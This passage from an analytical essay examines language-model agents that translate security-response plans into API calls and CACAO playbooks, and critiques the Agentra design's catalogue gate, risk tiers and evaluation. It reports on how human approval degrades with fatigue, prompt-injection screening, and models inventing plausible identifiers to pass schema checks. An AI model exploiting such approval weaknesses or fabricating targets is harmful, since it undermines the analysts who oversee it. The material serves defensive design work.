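Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A vague plan tends to have several vague steps, so errors would cluster in the vaguest plans, and more of the other plans would be correct than this calculation suggests. But steps from real plans are probably harder than the test queries, which would lower the accuracy for each step. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

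The calculation, like top-1 accuracy and MRR, doesn't distinguish harmful errors from minor ones. In the threat-hunting plan, a system that chooses `file_info` when the plan calls for `file_del` wastes a little time. A system that makes the opposite mistake deletes a file that an analyst wanted to examine, which may be the best evidence of how the intruder got in. The difference hardly matters if a person checks each suggestion, but evaluating an agent that acts on the first suggestion would require a separate score for actions that are hard to undo.

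An API call needs arguments, login details and the address of the receiving system as well as the correct operation. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) point out in *CCR* that neither APIRO nor IRP2API builds this full request. Sworna and colleagues had left that to future research. APIRO shows the user which parameters an operation takes but doesn't fill them in. In the phished employee example, even a tool with a perfect score would supply only the operations, and the plan would still lack other details such as the laptop's identifier and the order of the steps. If, for illustration, each step's arguments were correct 95% of the time, the chance of getting a five-step plan entirely right would fall from 66% to about 51%.

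Zych and colleagues work on the step after matching. Their registry holds entries for calling security tools from playbooks in the CACAO format, which they generated from the vendors' API specifications with some help from a language model. Of 713 entries for eight APIs, 675 produced well-formed requests in a local test. But 461 had no address that software could use directly, often because the vendor's specification has only a placeholder for each customer's server. The researchers could test only one of the eight APIs on a live system without special access, and they used it to run five lookups in a public database of software vulnerabilities. None of these tests changed anything on a real system, so they don't show whether an entry for isolating a computer would work in a particular company.

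Matches also go out of date. Zych and colleagues cite a study of 2,224 API specifications in which 251 versions introduced changes that can break existing software. In 87% of those cases, the provider had not first marked the old operation as outdated. A match that a SOC checked in January could fail by June or need another argument.

A catalogue makes matching easier, because software has far fewer ways to go wrong when choosing among the four actions in *C* than among 815. But if it must always choose an action, it will match "inform the manager" to one of the four, most likely `create_ticket`. The policy gate will then allow the call, because every action the software can choose is in the catalogue. To prevent this, the software needs the option to answer that no listed action fits.

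## Language models as translators: from policy to API call and from playbook to CACAO

APIRO finds an operation and leaves the user to fill in the arguments. A language model can write the whole call, such as `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)`. It can also split a plan into steps first, so the user doesn't have to type a query for each one. But it can write an equally well-formed call when nothing it has read identifies the laptop.

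Two experiments from 2025 tested language models as translators, one from written security policies to lists of Windows functions and the other from vendors' playbooks to the CACAO format. Both produced large improvements over simpler methods, but neither measured whether a model picks the right machine, account or domain.

### From a policy to Windows functions

In *On Automating Security Policies with Contemporary LLMs*, Fernández Saura, Jayaram and colleagues (2025) used two language models in sequence. The first splits a policy into tasks. For example, it might split "isolate compromised network segments" into identifying the active connections, disabling certain network interfaces and updating the firewall rules. The second then writes the API calls for each task.

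Software first compares the task with the documentation of every available function and gives the model the *K* most similar descriptions. This method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses embeddings as APIRO does, but each list of numbers represents a whole passage instead of a word. To cover a new product, the SOC only has to add the product's documentation to the database.

The policies came from a public collection maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organization. Fernández Saura and colleagues randomly selected ten policies for Windows computers and dropped four because they explicitly involved people, for example in issuing new security badges or locking equipment away. Ten policies are too few to estimate reliably how common such policies are, but these four had the same problem as "inform the manager", and a SOC in the middle of an incident cannot set them aside as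 the researchers did.

The other six policies contained 14 tasks. The researchers wrote the correct calls for each task by hand, collected the documentation of 2,637 Windows functions from Microsoft's website, and checked that it covered every function in their answers. They used Llama-3-70b to split the policies because smaller models did this much less accurately. They then compared how well Llama-3-70b, Llama-3-8b and Mixtral-8x7b wrote the calls.

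The scores combine two measures:

> precision = correct calls in the output / all calls in the output
>
> recall = correct calls in the output / all calls in the reference answer
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one task, the reference answer had three functions, including `GetLogicalDriveStrings`, which lists a computer's drives. With the documentation, Llama-3-70b returned all three and a fourth, `GetLogicalDrives`. Its precision was therefore 75%, its recall 100% and its F1 86%. Without the documentation, it returned five functions for examining running programs, none of them correct.

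Retrieval raised F1 by about 22 percentage points on average. Llama-3-70b gained the most, 37 points, and the smaller models with documentation matched or beat Llama-3-70b without it. There were only 14 tasks, so a 22-point gain is equivalent to about three tasks going from entirely wrong to entirely right.

The models did better without documentation than the researchers had expected, probably because their training data included material about Windows. In a task that involved deleting a value from the Windows registry, which stores settings, Llama-3-70b got four of the five functions right without documentation. Its training data presumably included much less about security products with few users or a company's own software, so retrieving documentation should matter more for those.

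### A search that could not fail

The gain from retrieval is an optimistic estimate because, for each task, the researchers set *K* to the smallest number of descriptions that included every function in the reference answer. The model therefore always received all the correct functions, with as few irrelevant ones as the ranking allowed. A working system cannot choose *K* this way because it would need to know the answer in advance.

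*K* was 17 for the task about drives and 54 for the one about the registry. A system that always retrieved ten descriptions would have missed at least one necessary function for each task. The model might still have produced the missing function from its training, as it did with most of the registry functions, but that success would not have come from retrieval. A more realistic test would use one value of *K* for every task and report how often a necessary function was missing. Newer models can process much more text at once, so a developer could set *K* high with less of a drawback, though the model would have more wrong functions to choose from.

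The scoring may be too strict, because there is often more than one way to do something in Windows, and the extra `GetLogicalDrives` counted as an error although it only reads information. APIRO's top-1 accuracy of 91.9% isn't a useful comparison, because a task here can need several functions, while an APIRO query needs one operation.

The larger omission is that the published examples compare only function names and leave out the arguments. One reference answer includes `RegDeleteValue`, which deletes a registry value, but the example does not specify which value. A model that names this function scores a point whether it would delete a setting left behind by malware or one that the payroll program needs to start. The formulas also ignore the order of the calls.

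Windows functions would also make a poor catalogue, because the SOC could learn little about the worst case from a long, exact list of functions such as `RegDeleteValue`. The entry `isolate_host` at least describes an effect that a manager can understand and approve.

### What a CACAO playbook contains

CACAO, a format published by the standards organization OASIS, can express an instruction such as "if the laptop is offline, send someone to unplug it", which a list of function names cannot. Agentra writes its response plans in CACAO. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, completed in November 2023, defines a playbook as a JSON file built from steps.

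CACAO has eight types of workflow step. `start` and `end` mark the limits of the workflow, and `action` executes commands. `playbook-action` runs another playbook, `parallel` starts several branches together, and `if-condition`, `while-condition` and `switch-condition` control which step runs next.

An `action` step must have at least one command and an agent. In CACAO, "agent" means whoever or whatever carries out the command, such as a person, the SOC or a program, and doesn't imply AI. The step can also list targets to carry out the command against. Variables stand for values that change from incident to incident. Their names begin and end with two underscores, and the suffix `:value` inserts the current value.

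The example below shows how the SOC could write "Contain the affected machine". It follows the conventions that COSSAS's *Executable playbooks* describes for SOARCA, an open-source program for running CACAO playbooks. The security product and its web interface are invented, the identifiers are shortened, and the login details and other steps are left out.

```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__device_id__": {
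      "type": "string",
      "description": "The console's ID for the affected laptop",
      "external": true
    }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "action--isolate": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Contain the affected machine",
      "commands": [{
        "type": "http-api",
        "playbook_activity": "disconnect-system",
        "command": "POST /devices/__device_id__:value/isolate HTTP/1.1"
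      }],
      "agent": "soarca--http",
      "targets": ["http-api--console"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_success": "action--reset-password",
      "on_failure": "action--send-technician"
    }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "soarca--http": { "type": "soarca", "name": "soarca-http-api" }
  },
  "target_definitions": {
    "http-api--console": {
      "type": "http-api",
      "name": "Laptop security console",
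      "address": { "dname": ["console.company.example"] }
    }
  }
}
```

When the playbook runs, the alert or an earlier lookup supplies the ID of laptop-17. SOARCA inserts it into the command and sends the request to the console, which isolates the laptop. If the isolation step fails or takes longer than 60 seconds, the workflow moves to the step that sends a technician.

The target in this file is the console because it receives the request. The laptop appears only inside the command, as a variable. A policy gate that reads only the `targets` field would find the same console whether the playbook isolates a trainee's laptop or the payroll server. To check which machine the step affects, the gate has to read the command after SOARCA has inserted the ID.

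SOARCA doesn't replace undefined variables, so if the ID is missing, the request goes out with the placeholder still in it. The console will probably reject it, which is much better than isolating the wrong machine. OASIS lets each implementation decide what counts as success, so a less strict implementation might mark the step successful once the console accepts the request, even if the laptop is offline and hasn't received the command.

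The `playbook_activity` field contains a label from a standard vocabulary, in which `disconnect-system` means disconnecting a compromised system from the network. A gate has to check the command itself against its catalogue, not just this label, because the label only describes the command. An author or a language model could attach `disconnect-system` to a request that deletes the device's records.

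Besides web requests, CACAO allows whole scripts in Bash or PowerShell, which are general-purpose tools for controlling a computer. These scripts can be hard to check, partly because authors must encode complex ones in base64, which people cannot read without decoding. One PowerShell example in the specification turns off Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, partly by changing registry values. Such a script may have a legitimate use, since CACAO also covers simulated attacks, but a catalogue entry for all PowerShell commands would be as broad as `code_exec`.

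In CACAO, the agent for a manual command such as "Inform the manager" is a person, and the format has fields for that person's name, email address and telephone number. So a test using CACAO could probably have kept the four policies that Fernández Saura and colleagues had to drop.

### OpenC2, a common vocabulary for commands

The web request in the example works with only one product. If the SOC changes vendors, somebody has to rewrite it. OpenC2, another OASIS standard, avoids this by giving different products a common language. Version 2.0 of its specification defines a command as an action, such as `deny`, paired with a target. Arguments can add details such as a start time or a duration.

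A CACAO step can carry an OpenC2 command. The example in the CACAO specification uses `deny` to block a network connection from one address to port 80 of another, and a firewall from any vendor would carry it out if it supports OpenC2. The SOC could use a similar command to block the attacker's domain.

An action such as `deny` is too broad to be a catalogue entry on its own, so the SOC would at least have to list pairs, such as `deny` with a domain. Each OpenC2 actuator profile similarly defines the actions, targets and arguments for one kind of function. But a profile describes which commands suit that function, and the SOC would still have to decide which of them its agent may use.

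OpenC2 also does not help with choosing a response. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) leaves that choice out of its scope and calls such a language "necessary but insufficient" for a fast, coordinated response.

### Forty vendor playbooks in a new format

Rewriting a playbook in CACAO by hand is slow, and it is easy to lose a branch or connect two steps wrongly. Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy to Standard*, tested whether language models could do the translation. They used 40 playbooks from three SOAR products: 20 from Phantom, 10 from Fortinet and 10 from Demisto. They translated ten of the 40 into CACAO by hand as reference answers.

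All 40 playbooks were already structured, machine-readable files, so the translation began with labelled steps and connections, which a plan in a Word file does not have. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to free text, which is where most organizations would need the help.

The model did the translation in four parts:

1. It extracted general information, such as the playbook's name, description and type.
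2. It listed the steps and assigned each one a CACAO type.
3. It added the properties of each step, such as the condition it tests and the step that follows it.
4. It collected the variables, with their names, types and descriptions.

A syntax checker then compared the output with a schema, which formally defines the fields a CACAO file must have and the type of value each takes. When the researchers instead asked for the whole translation at once, the number of errors tripled.

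They tried several additions to the prompt with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the model to act as an expert had mixed results. Adding short extracts from the CACAO specification helped most, and alone cut the OpenAI models' syntax errors by about 83%. Compared with a basic prompt, all the techniques together reduced errors by 84% for GPT-4o and by an average of 73% across the three models.

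A file can be free of syntax errors and still describe the wrong workflow, so Akbari Gurabi and colleagues also compared the translations with their ten reference answers. They treated each workflow as a graph, with steps as points and the connections between them as lines, and measured the graph edit distance. This is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one graph into the other. They normalized it as follows:

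> normalized distance = edits needed / (steps and connections in both graphs)

A score of 0 means that the workflows are identical. GPT-4o averaged about 0.15. If a playbook and its translation each have ten steps in a straight line, joined by nine connections, the two graphs have 38 steps and connections in total, and a score of 0.15 corresponds to roughly six edits. One misplaced step can require several edits, so there may be only two or three real mistakes. Such a translation is a good first draft if someone will check it, but it is not good enough to run unattended.

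The distance also does not show how much a mistake matters. Leaving out a step that adds a note to a ticket may produce the same score as leaving out the step that checks whether an account belongs to an administrator.

### The fields that the translation left out

The translation left out agents, targets and commands. The researchers had changed the official schema so that the checker ignored these fields, which let them concentrate on the workflow. This limits what the 84% figure means, because the official format requires a command and an agent in every `action` step. A file without them could pass the modified check and still not be a valid CACAO playbook, let alone one that SOARCA could run.

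The table compares the test with the details that the plan for the phished employee lacked.

| Detail missing from the written plan | Where CACAO records it | Did the models translate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Agents and targets | No |
| Operation | Commands | No |
| Target identifier | A variable, or the command or target itself | Only the variable's name, type and description |
| Preconditions | An `if-condition` step | Yes |
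| Order | `on_completion` or `on_success` | Yes |
| What to do on failure | `on_failure` | Yes |
| Who may approve | A manual command before the action | No, though the step's name may mention it |

The models therefore translated the logic of a response but left out most of the parts of an API call. Akbari Gurabi and colleagues suggest that a SOAR platform could run the translated playbooks once they pass the check. But they acknowledge that someone still has to add the missing fields by hand, and they list automating that step as future work.

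The results for variables are discouraging for anyone who wants to add those fields. All three models extracted variables best with the basic prompt. Adding extracts from the specification, which had greatly reduced syntax errors, lowered Llama's accuracy on variables by more than 18%. The researchers think the models confused variables belonging to one step with those belonging to the whole playbook. They considered variables less important than the workflow, which is reasonable if a person will finish the file, but in a containment step the variable determines which laptop is disconnected.

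### Valid syntax, invented values

Akbari Gurabi and colleagues warn that a model under pressure to complete every field may invent information instead of leaving the field empty. Agents and commands are where this pressure would be strongest, because the official schema requires them. Suppose that a model translates "Contain the affected machine" and the checker reports that the step has no command. The model could add this:

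> `POST /devices/laptop-71/isolate HTTP/1.1`

The error disappears, since the schema only requires text in this field. But the plan never mentioned laptop-71, which may belong to somebody in another department. The invented name is also harder to notice than the gap was, because a reviewer who sees an empty field knows that something is missing.

A CACAO variable can be set to null to record that its value is unknown. OASIS distinguishes this from an empty string, which means the value is known to be empty. A faithful translation would put `__device_id__:value` in the command and leave the variable null until an ID is available from the incident. The schema accepts both this version and the one with an invented ID, so telling them apart requires another check.

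Akbari Gurabi and colleagues found the same tension when they asked models to correct their own errors. They sent each translation back with a list of its syntax errors, up to five times. This almost eliminated the OpenAI models' syntax errors, and the workflow graphs stayed about as accurate as before. But the general information became less accurate in some configurations, by up to 19% for GPT-4o. The researchers considered the trade-off worthwhile, and it probably is for names and descriptions. But they didn't test the effect on commands or targets, where a plausible but invented value could disconnect the wrong machine.

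Measuring the accuracy of those fields would also require different scores. For text, the researchers used a measure of how many characters a person would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to correct it:

> similarity = 1 − (edits needed / length of the longer text)

This makes sense for a description, where a small difference in wording rarely matters. But "laptop-71" differs from "laptop-17" by one swap in nine characters, so it would score 0.89 while identifying the wrong computer. For fields that use a fixed vocabulary, such as the activities in a playbook, the evaluation measured only recall, so a model's score did not drop when it added activities that were not in the original. A test of containment actions should require identifiers to match exactly and penalize every extra action.

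The timing of the translation also matters. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, the OpenAI models sometimes gave different answers to the same request, for example about which step comes next. If the SOC translates its playbooks in advance, an analyst can correct one version and keep it. This is affordable, as a translation with GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.23. An agent that translates the plan during each incident might follow a slightly different, unreviewed version every time.

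The SOC could also build the catalogue from a set of reviewed playbooks, allowing only the commands they contain, so that every approved plan would fit it. It could not do this with the translations from the experiment, because they contain no commands.

### Commands and targets in 2026

Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, and no published study seems to have repeated either one with newer models. Current models would probably make fewer syntax errors and choose functions more accurately. They would still not find the laptop's ID in a plan that doesn't contain it, although a model with access to the company's inventory could look it up.

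Research from 2026 does fill in commands and targets, but it starts from vendors' specifications. Zych and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help write the commands, targets and login requirements for their registry. The specifications already defined each operation and its parameters, so nobody had to work out what an instruction like "secure the account" means.

In their method, ordinary code extracts the facts of each operation from the vendor's specification, generates the identifiers and connects the parts of the file. The language model names the action, writes the command text and chooses the activity label. In their comparison, a purely rule-based translation preserved the API's technical structure more reliably, and the model contributed mainly the activity labels. For the phished employee, this suggests letting the model interpret the written step while code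 copies the laptop's ID from the inventory.

Zych and colleagues also added a check for errors that schema validation would miss, such as a wrong HTTP method. The method is the word at the start of a web request that determines what the request does. In a typical API, `GET /users/d.moreau` reads an account and `DELETE /users/d.moreau` removes it. Their software compares each entry with the vendor's specification in up to nine respects and accepts it if the average score is at least 0.8. Of the 713 entries, 588 passed, and the rest remain in the registry, marked for review.

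Averaging the checks is a strange way to decide whether an entry passes, because an entry can fail one check completely and another partly and still meet the threshold. An entry whose only fault was `DELETE` in place of `GET` could therefore pass. For commands that can do damage, it would be safer to require a perfect score on the method and the parameters and to average only the other checks.

This kind of comparison works because the vendor's specification contains the right answer. A plan written for people often leaves it out, as with the laptop that nobody named. The best available check is then to look for each ID in the alert, the inventory or another trusted record. That would catch an invented ID, but not a real one that belongs to the wrong machine.

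Giving the software less to write also reduces the problem. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that assembles response playbooks from predefined actions such as `REVOKE_SESSION`, `RESTRICT_PRIVILEGES` and `QUARANTINE_ACCESS`. It sends playbooks with a high expected impact to analysts and starts with a dry run, which shows what would happen without changing anything. `REVOKE_SESSION` would close a gap in the plan for the phished employee, where changing the password may leave the attacker logged in. The system still has to choose whose session to end, and a dry run helps with that only if a person or other software notices that the name is wrong.

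## Agentra: an action catalogue as the last gate

Agentra, the incident response system that Patel and colleagues designed, has other safeguards besides its catalogue. Language models write and review the plan, and an analyst approves it, before any call reaches the catalogue check. The design is useful to study because readers can use its full public algorithm to trace what happens to a plan when one of the checks fails.

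### From an alert to an executed action

Agentra doesn't detect attacks. It starts from an alert raised by the organization's existing security products and proceeds as follows:

1. Software turns the alert into a structured record with the evidence, severity, timeline and probable attack technique.
2. A language model called the Moderator gathers related material, both from inside the organization (logs, configurations, policies) and from outside threat reports. It rejects or rewrites anything that looks like a planted instruction.
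3. A second model, the Planner, uses this material and a library of stored playbooks to draft a response plan, in CACAO format in the experiments.
4. One or more Validators, also language models, vote on the plan. It needs at least *k* approvals from *n* Validators. If it gets fewer, the Planner revises it, and after a fixed number of failed rounds the case goes to the SOC.
5. An analyst approves or rejects the whole plan.
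6. Software checks whether the systems concerned have changed since the Planner drafted the plan. If they have, it discards the plan and the analysis starts again.
7. Software goes through the actions one at a time, checking and executing each before it looks at the next.

The Planner cannot execute anything and reads outside material only after the Moderator has screened it. That should make prompt injection harder, but the screening depends on a model. Patel and colleagues left tests against planted instructions for later work.

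Step 7 contains the catalogue. In simplified form, the loop is:

```
for each action a in the plan:
    if a is not in C:               stop (refused: catalogue)
    if a fails the sanity check:    stop (refused: consistency)
    if a lacks the approval
       that its risk requires:      stop (on hold)
    execute a, then record it in the log
```

The sanity check tests the plan for contradictions. For example, if the first action cuts a server off from the network, a later action that needs to reach that server can't work. The log is append-only, and each batch of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous batch, so altering an old entry would leave evidence.

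### The risk score and its three tiers

The last check in the loop estimates how much damage an action could do:

> Risk(*a*) = *f*(κ(*a*), β(*a*), ρ(*a*))

Here κ is asset criticality (how important the affected system is), β is blast radius (how much of the organization the action affects), and ρ is reversibility (how easily staff can undo the action). Fixed thresholds sort the score into three authorization tiers: advise, approve and senior approve. An analyst has already approved the whole plan by this point, so "advise" presumably requires nothing further, while the top tier requires someone more senior.

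Patel and colleagues do not give a formula for *f*. Suppose a SOC scores each input from 1 to 3, with 3 the worst, and adds up the scores. Suppose also that its catalogue includes an action that erases a machine.

| Call | Criticality | Blast radius | Difficulty of undoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `isolate_host(host = payroll-server)` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
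| `wipe_host(host = laptop-17)` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The catalogue check does not distinguish between the first two calls. The risk score improves on this by taking the target into account, so the call to isolate the payroll server would go to a senior person even though `isolate_host` is on the list.

The third row shows a weakness of adding the inputs. Erasing a laptop is permanent, but it scores lower than isolating a server, which staff can reconnect. A SOC could avoid this by sending every irreversible action to the top tier, whatever its total. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar approval gate that classifies actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that a very fine classification is a burden to maintain.

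Reversibility is also hard to define. Staff can reconnect the payroll server in minutes, but if it was offline when salaries were due, people still get paid late. In Agentra's experiments, the values came from a static map of which services depend on which, so the payroll server would be equally critical on every day of the month.

The score also measures how bad a mistake would be, not whether the call is a mistake. If the Planner writes laptop-71 instead of laptop-17, the total is still 3 as long as both are ordinary laptops.

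### What an analyst's approval adds and costs

An analyst might notice that laptop-71 belongs to someone in another department. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work, partly because analysts add judgement about context. But approval helps only if the analyst examines the request and has enough information to judge it.

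Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the information matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
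|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers more information clearly helped. It is less certain that rearranging it helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers, and SOC analysts should know more about what they are approving. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than an analyst whose requests are nearly all safe.

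People become less careful as they approve more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, and Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline is worrying for a SOC that asks its analysts to approve actions all day.

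Agentra asks for approval of a whole plan first, which may be better than asking about each call. Anthropic found that ordinary users of the same coding agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, since some of them probably rejected a safe plan because they wanted something else done.

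Asking more often can reduce safety if it tires the reviewer enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, counting those the reviewer never saw. These results depend largely on the assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. They also suggest that an intruder could set off dozens of harmless alerts so that the important plan reaches a tired analyst.

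Approval also takes time. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the fastest intruder it observed in 2025 spread to a second machine in 27 seconds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Planner, Agentra took about 40 seconds per event, not counting the time a real person would need to review the plan.

Leaving decisions to a model to save time risks missing attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's infrastructure and had a language model sort security alerts. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks. It did much better when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited which of the others it could close. In three simulations with these rules, it dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, though it dismissed four in three further simulations. Fixed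 rules could divide containment work similarly. The sensible compromise for a SOC is probably to let the agent isolate ordinary laptops immediately but make it wait for approval before doing anything that would interrupt other people's work. Agentra's tiers could express that rule, but its algorithm requires an analyst to approve every plan, even one that only isolates a laptop.

### A plan without API calls

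Patel and colleagues credit the IRP-to-API mapping problem to Sworna and colleagues, and write that Agentra's catalogue addresses it because actions outside the catalogue cannot execute. This prevents calls to operations that nobody approved, which are one result of a bad match. But the Planner still has to choose the call and fill in its arguments. If the catalogue contains both `reset_user` and `disable_user`, the gate will accept either one for "Secure the account", with any account name.

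The plan that Patel and colleagues publish as an example makes the gap easy to see. The alert concerns somebody listing the organization's administrator accounts in bulk, which intruders do to find accounts worth stealing. After two rounds between Planner and Validator, Agentra produced a plan with three steps:

| Step | Command in the plan | What an API call would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Enable account monitoring | "Enhanced account monitoring with LDAP activity baselining." | The monitoring product, the accounts and the period that counts as normal |
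| Analyse authentication logs | "Cross-reference auth logs with domain-account enumeration." | The log system, a query and a time range |
| Monitor endpoint activity | "OS-level monitoring for anomalous LDAP client behavior." | The computers, the product and a definition of "anomalous" |

LDAP is a protocol that programs use to look things up in a company's directory of accounts. The plan's suggestions are reasonable for an analyst, but they are sentences in a field meant for commands. The plan assigns them to "identity" and "endpoint", which are areas of security rather than specific products. Somebody still has to map them to commands for specific products, as with a playbook in a Word file.

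Patel and colleagues mention isolating hosts, revoking tokens, blocking indicators of an attack and creating tickets as examples of actions in the catalogue. None of the plan's three steps is among them. If the catalogue contained only those four actions, the gate would refuse the plan at its first step, after the Validator and the analyst had both approved it. The plan also has no exact arguments to show an analyst, who would be in much the same position as the volunteers who saw only a short description.

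The plan nevertheless received a perfect score, because the evaluation compares labels. Each step cites an entry in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques. MITRE (2025) released version 1.0 in January 2025, with funding from the National Security Agency and two offices of the US Department of Defense. D3FEND is meant to give defenders a common vocabulary, so that different vendors use a term such as "isolation" to mean the same thing. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does not prescribe countermeasures, rank them or rate how well they work.

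For each attack, Patel and colleagues prepared a reference list of suitable D3FEND labels and calculated

> coverage = labels in both the plan and the reference list / labels in the reference list
>
> precision = labels in both the plan and the reference list / labels in the plan

The sample plan and the reference list cite the same three labels, D3-AM, D3-ANAA and D3-OSM, so both scores are 3/3 = 1.00. But the plan gives the wrong names for two of them. It calls D3-AM "Account Monitoring", but in MITRE's *Model*, a list of techniques for understanding one's own systems, D3-AM is "Access Modeling", a record of who has permission to use what. It calls D3-ANAA "Auth. Activity Analysis", but in MITRE's *Detect* the name is "Administrative Network Activity Analysis". The label for monitoring accounts of this kind is D3-DAM.

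The mistake did not affect the score because the plan and the reference list contain the same wrong labels. A plan can score 1.00 when two of its three labels don't fit their steps, so the score can hardly show that the steps would work as API calls.

### What the 120 events measured

Patel and colleagues tested Agentra on 120 events from three public datasets, of which 58 were attacks and 62 were harmless. The published rates imply that 30 of the harmless events were "stress cases", which the researchers had deliberately labelled as attacks. They rewrote the attack scenarios as log entries from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. For example, the theft of passwords from a Windows computer's memory became a command that an unapproved account ran inside a Kubernetes container.

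A plan counts as a response if it cites at least one label from the event's reference list, whatever else it contains, which is a low bar. An ordinary harmless event seems unable to count as a false alarm, because it has no attack technique and therefore no reference list. The results fit this reading, since all the reported false alarms are among the 30 stress cases.

The baseline, called A0, contains no language model and simply looks up a stored playbook for the attack technique in the alert. It responded to 32 of the 58 attacks and raised 15 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. The best full version of Agentra used the open models Qwen3-32B as Planner and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as Validator. It responded to 52 attacks and raised 14 false alarms:

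> precision = 52 / (52 + 14) ≈ 0.79
>
> recall = 52 / 58 ≈ 0.90
>
> F1 ≈ 0.84

Agentra found a relevant response for 20 more attacks than looking up playbooks did, with about the same number of false alarms, which is a substantial gain. The other four combinations of models scored between 0.63 and 0.81. Patel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

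They also added the components one at a time. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the Planner and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model, as the Validator.

| Configuration | What it adds | F1 | Stress cases with a response | Projected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Stored playbooks only | 0.61 | 50% | 0.0% |
| A1 | The Planner | 0.75 | 97% | 16.0% |
| A2 | The Validator | 0.77 | 83% | 17.5% |
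| A3 | Outside threat reports and the Moderator | 0.79 | 93% | 0.9% |
| A4 | The organization's own data | 0.81 | 90% | 0.0% |

The full system responded to all 58 attacks, but also to 27 of the 30 stress cases, in which the alert had the wrong label. An analyst would have had to recognize that the resulting plans were unnecessary. Simple lookup responded to half as many stress cases, but only because it had no stored playbook with a matching label for the rest.

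The last column looks much better because of how harm is defined. Patel and colleagues count a plan as harmful if it recommends an irreversible action for an event at the reconnaissance or discovery stage, when an intruder is still looking around. Isolating the payroll server on payday doesn't count, because staff can reconnect it. Erasing the wrong laptop doesn't count either if the attack has moved past those stages. A system can therefore respond to 90% of false alarms and still have a projected harm of 0.0%.

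Under this definition, any plan that fits a catalogue of reversible actions gets a perfect score of 0.0%. If the SOC in the phished employee example treats all four of its actions as reversible, even a plan that isolates every computer in the company gets that score.

None of the five configurations adds or removes Agentra's action catalogue, sanity check or risk score, so the experiment doesn't show what each contributed. Most of the fall in projected harm came at A3, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the threat reports, the Moderator and a check that limits which D3FEND labels a plan can cite. Having a second model, the Validator, review the plan did not help by itself, and projected harm rose in four of the five model combinations. With GPT-5 as Planner and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Validator, it rose from 14.2% to 33.3%, while the Validator rejected so many plans that recall fell from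 91% to 14%.

The 0.0% at A4 also only matches the baseline, since the stored playbooks never recommended an irreversible action at an early stage. The Planner introduced the harmful recommendations, and later components removed them. This is still useful, because the full system kept much of the Planner's gain in recall.

Patel and colleagues executed nothing on a live system and simulated the analyst's approval, so their results show the quality of plans, and readers have to infer the final loop's behaviour from the algorithm. To measure the catalogue's effect, researchers would have to run the same plans with and without it and compare what executes. The evaluation of Agent-Lock, another agent design, includes a similar test.

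### A plan that stops halfway

Suppose that the Planner handles the phished employee with four calls and that the catalogue is still {`isolate_host`, `reset_user`, `block_domain`, `create_ticket`}. The Planner wants to inform the manager by email, and neither the Validator nor the analyst notices that `send_email` isn't listed. The loop then produces this:

| Order | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
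| 1 | `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)` | Executed |
| 2 | `reset_user(user = d.moreau)` | Executed |
| 3 | `send_email(to = manager, ...)` | Refused, and the loop stops |
| 4 | `block_domain(domain = invoice-check.example)` | Never reached |

The catalogue has worked correctly, but the fake login page is still available to everyone else who received the phishing email. The algorithm ends with the status "deny", which a busy analyst could take to mean that no actions were executed. The log contains the two executed actions, but the algorithm has no step to undo them or continue to the fourth.

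The same thing happens when an action needs senior approval. The algorithm ends with the status "hold" and has no step for resuming. If staff run the plan again after approval, Agentra will reset d.moreau's password a second time, possibly just after d.moreau has received the password from the first reset.

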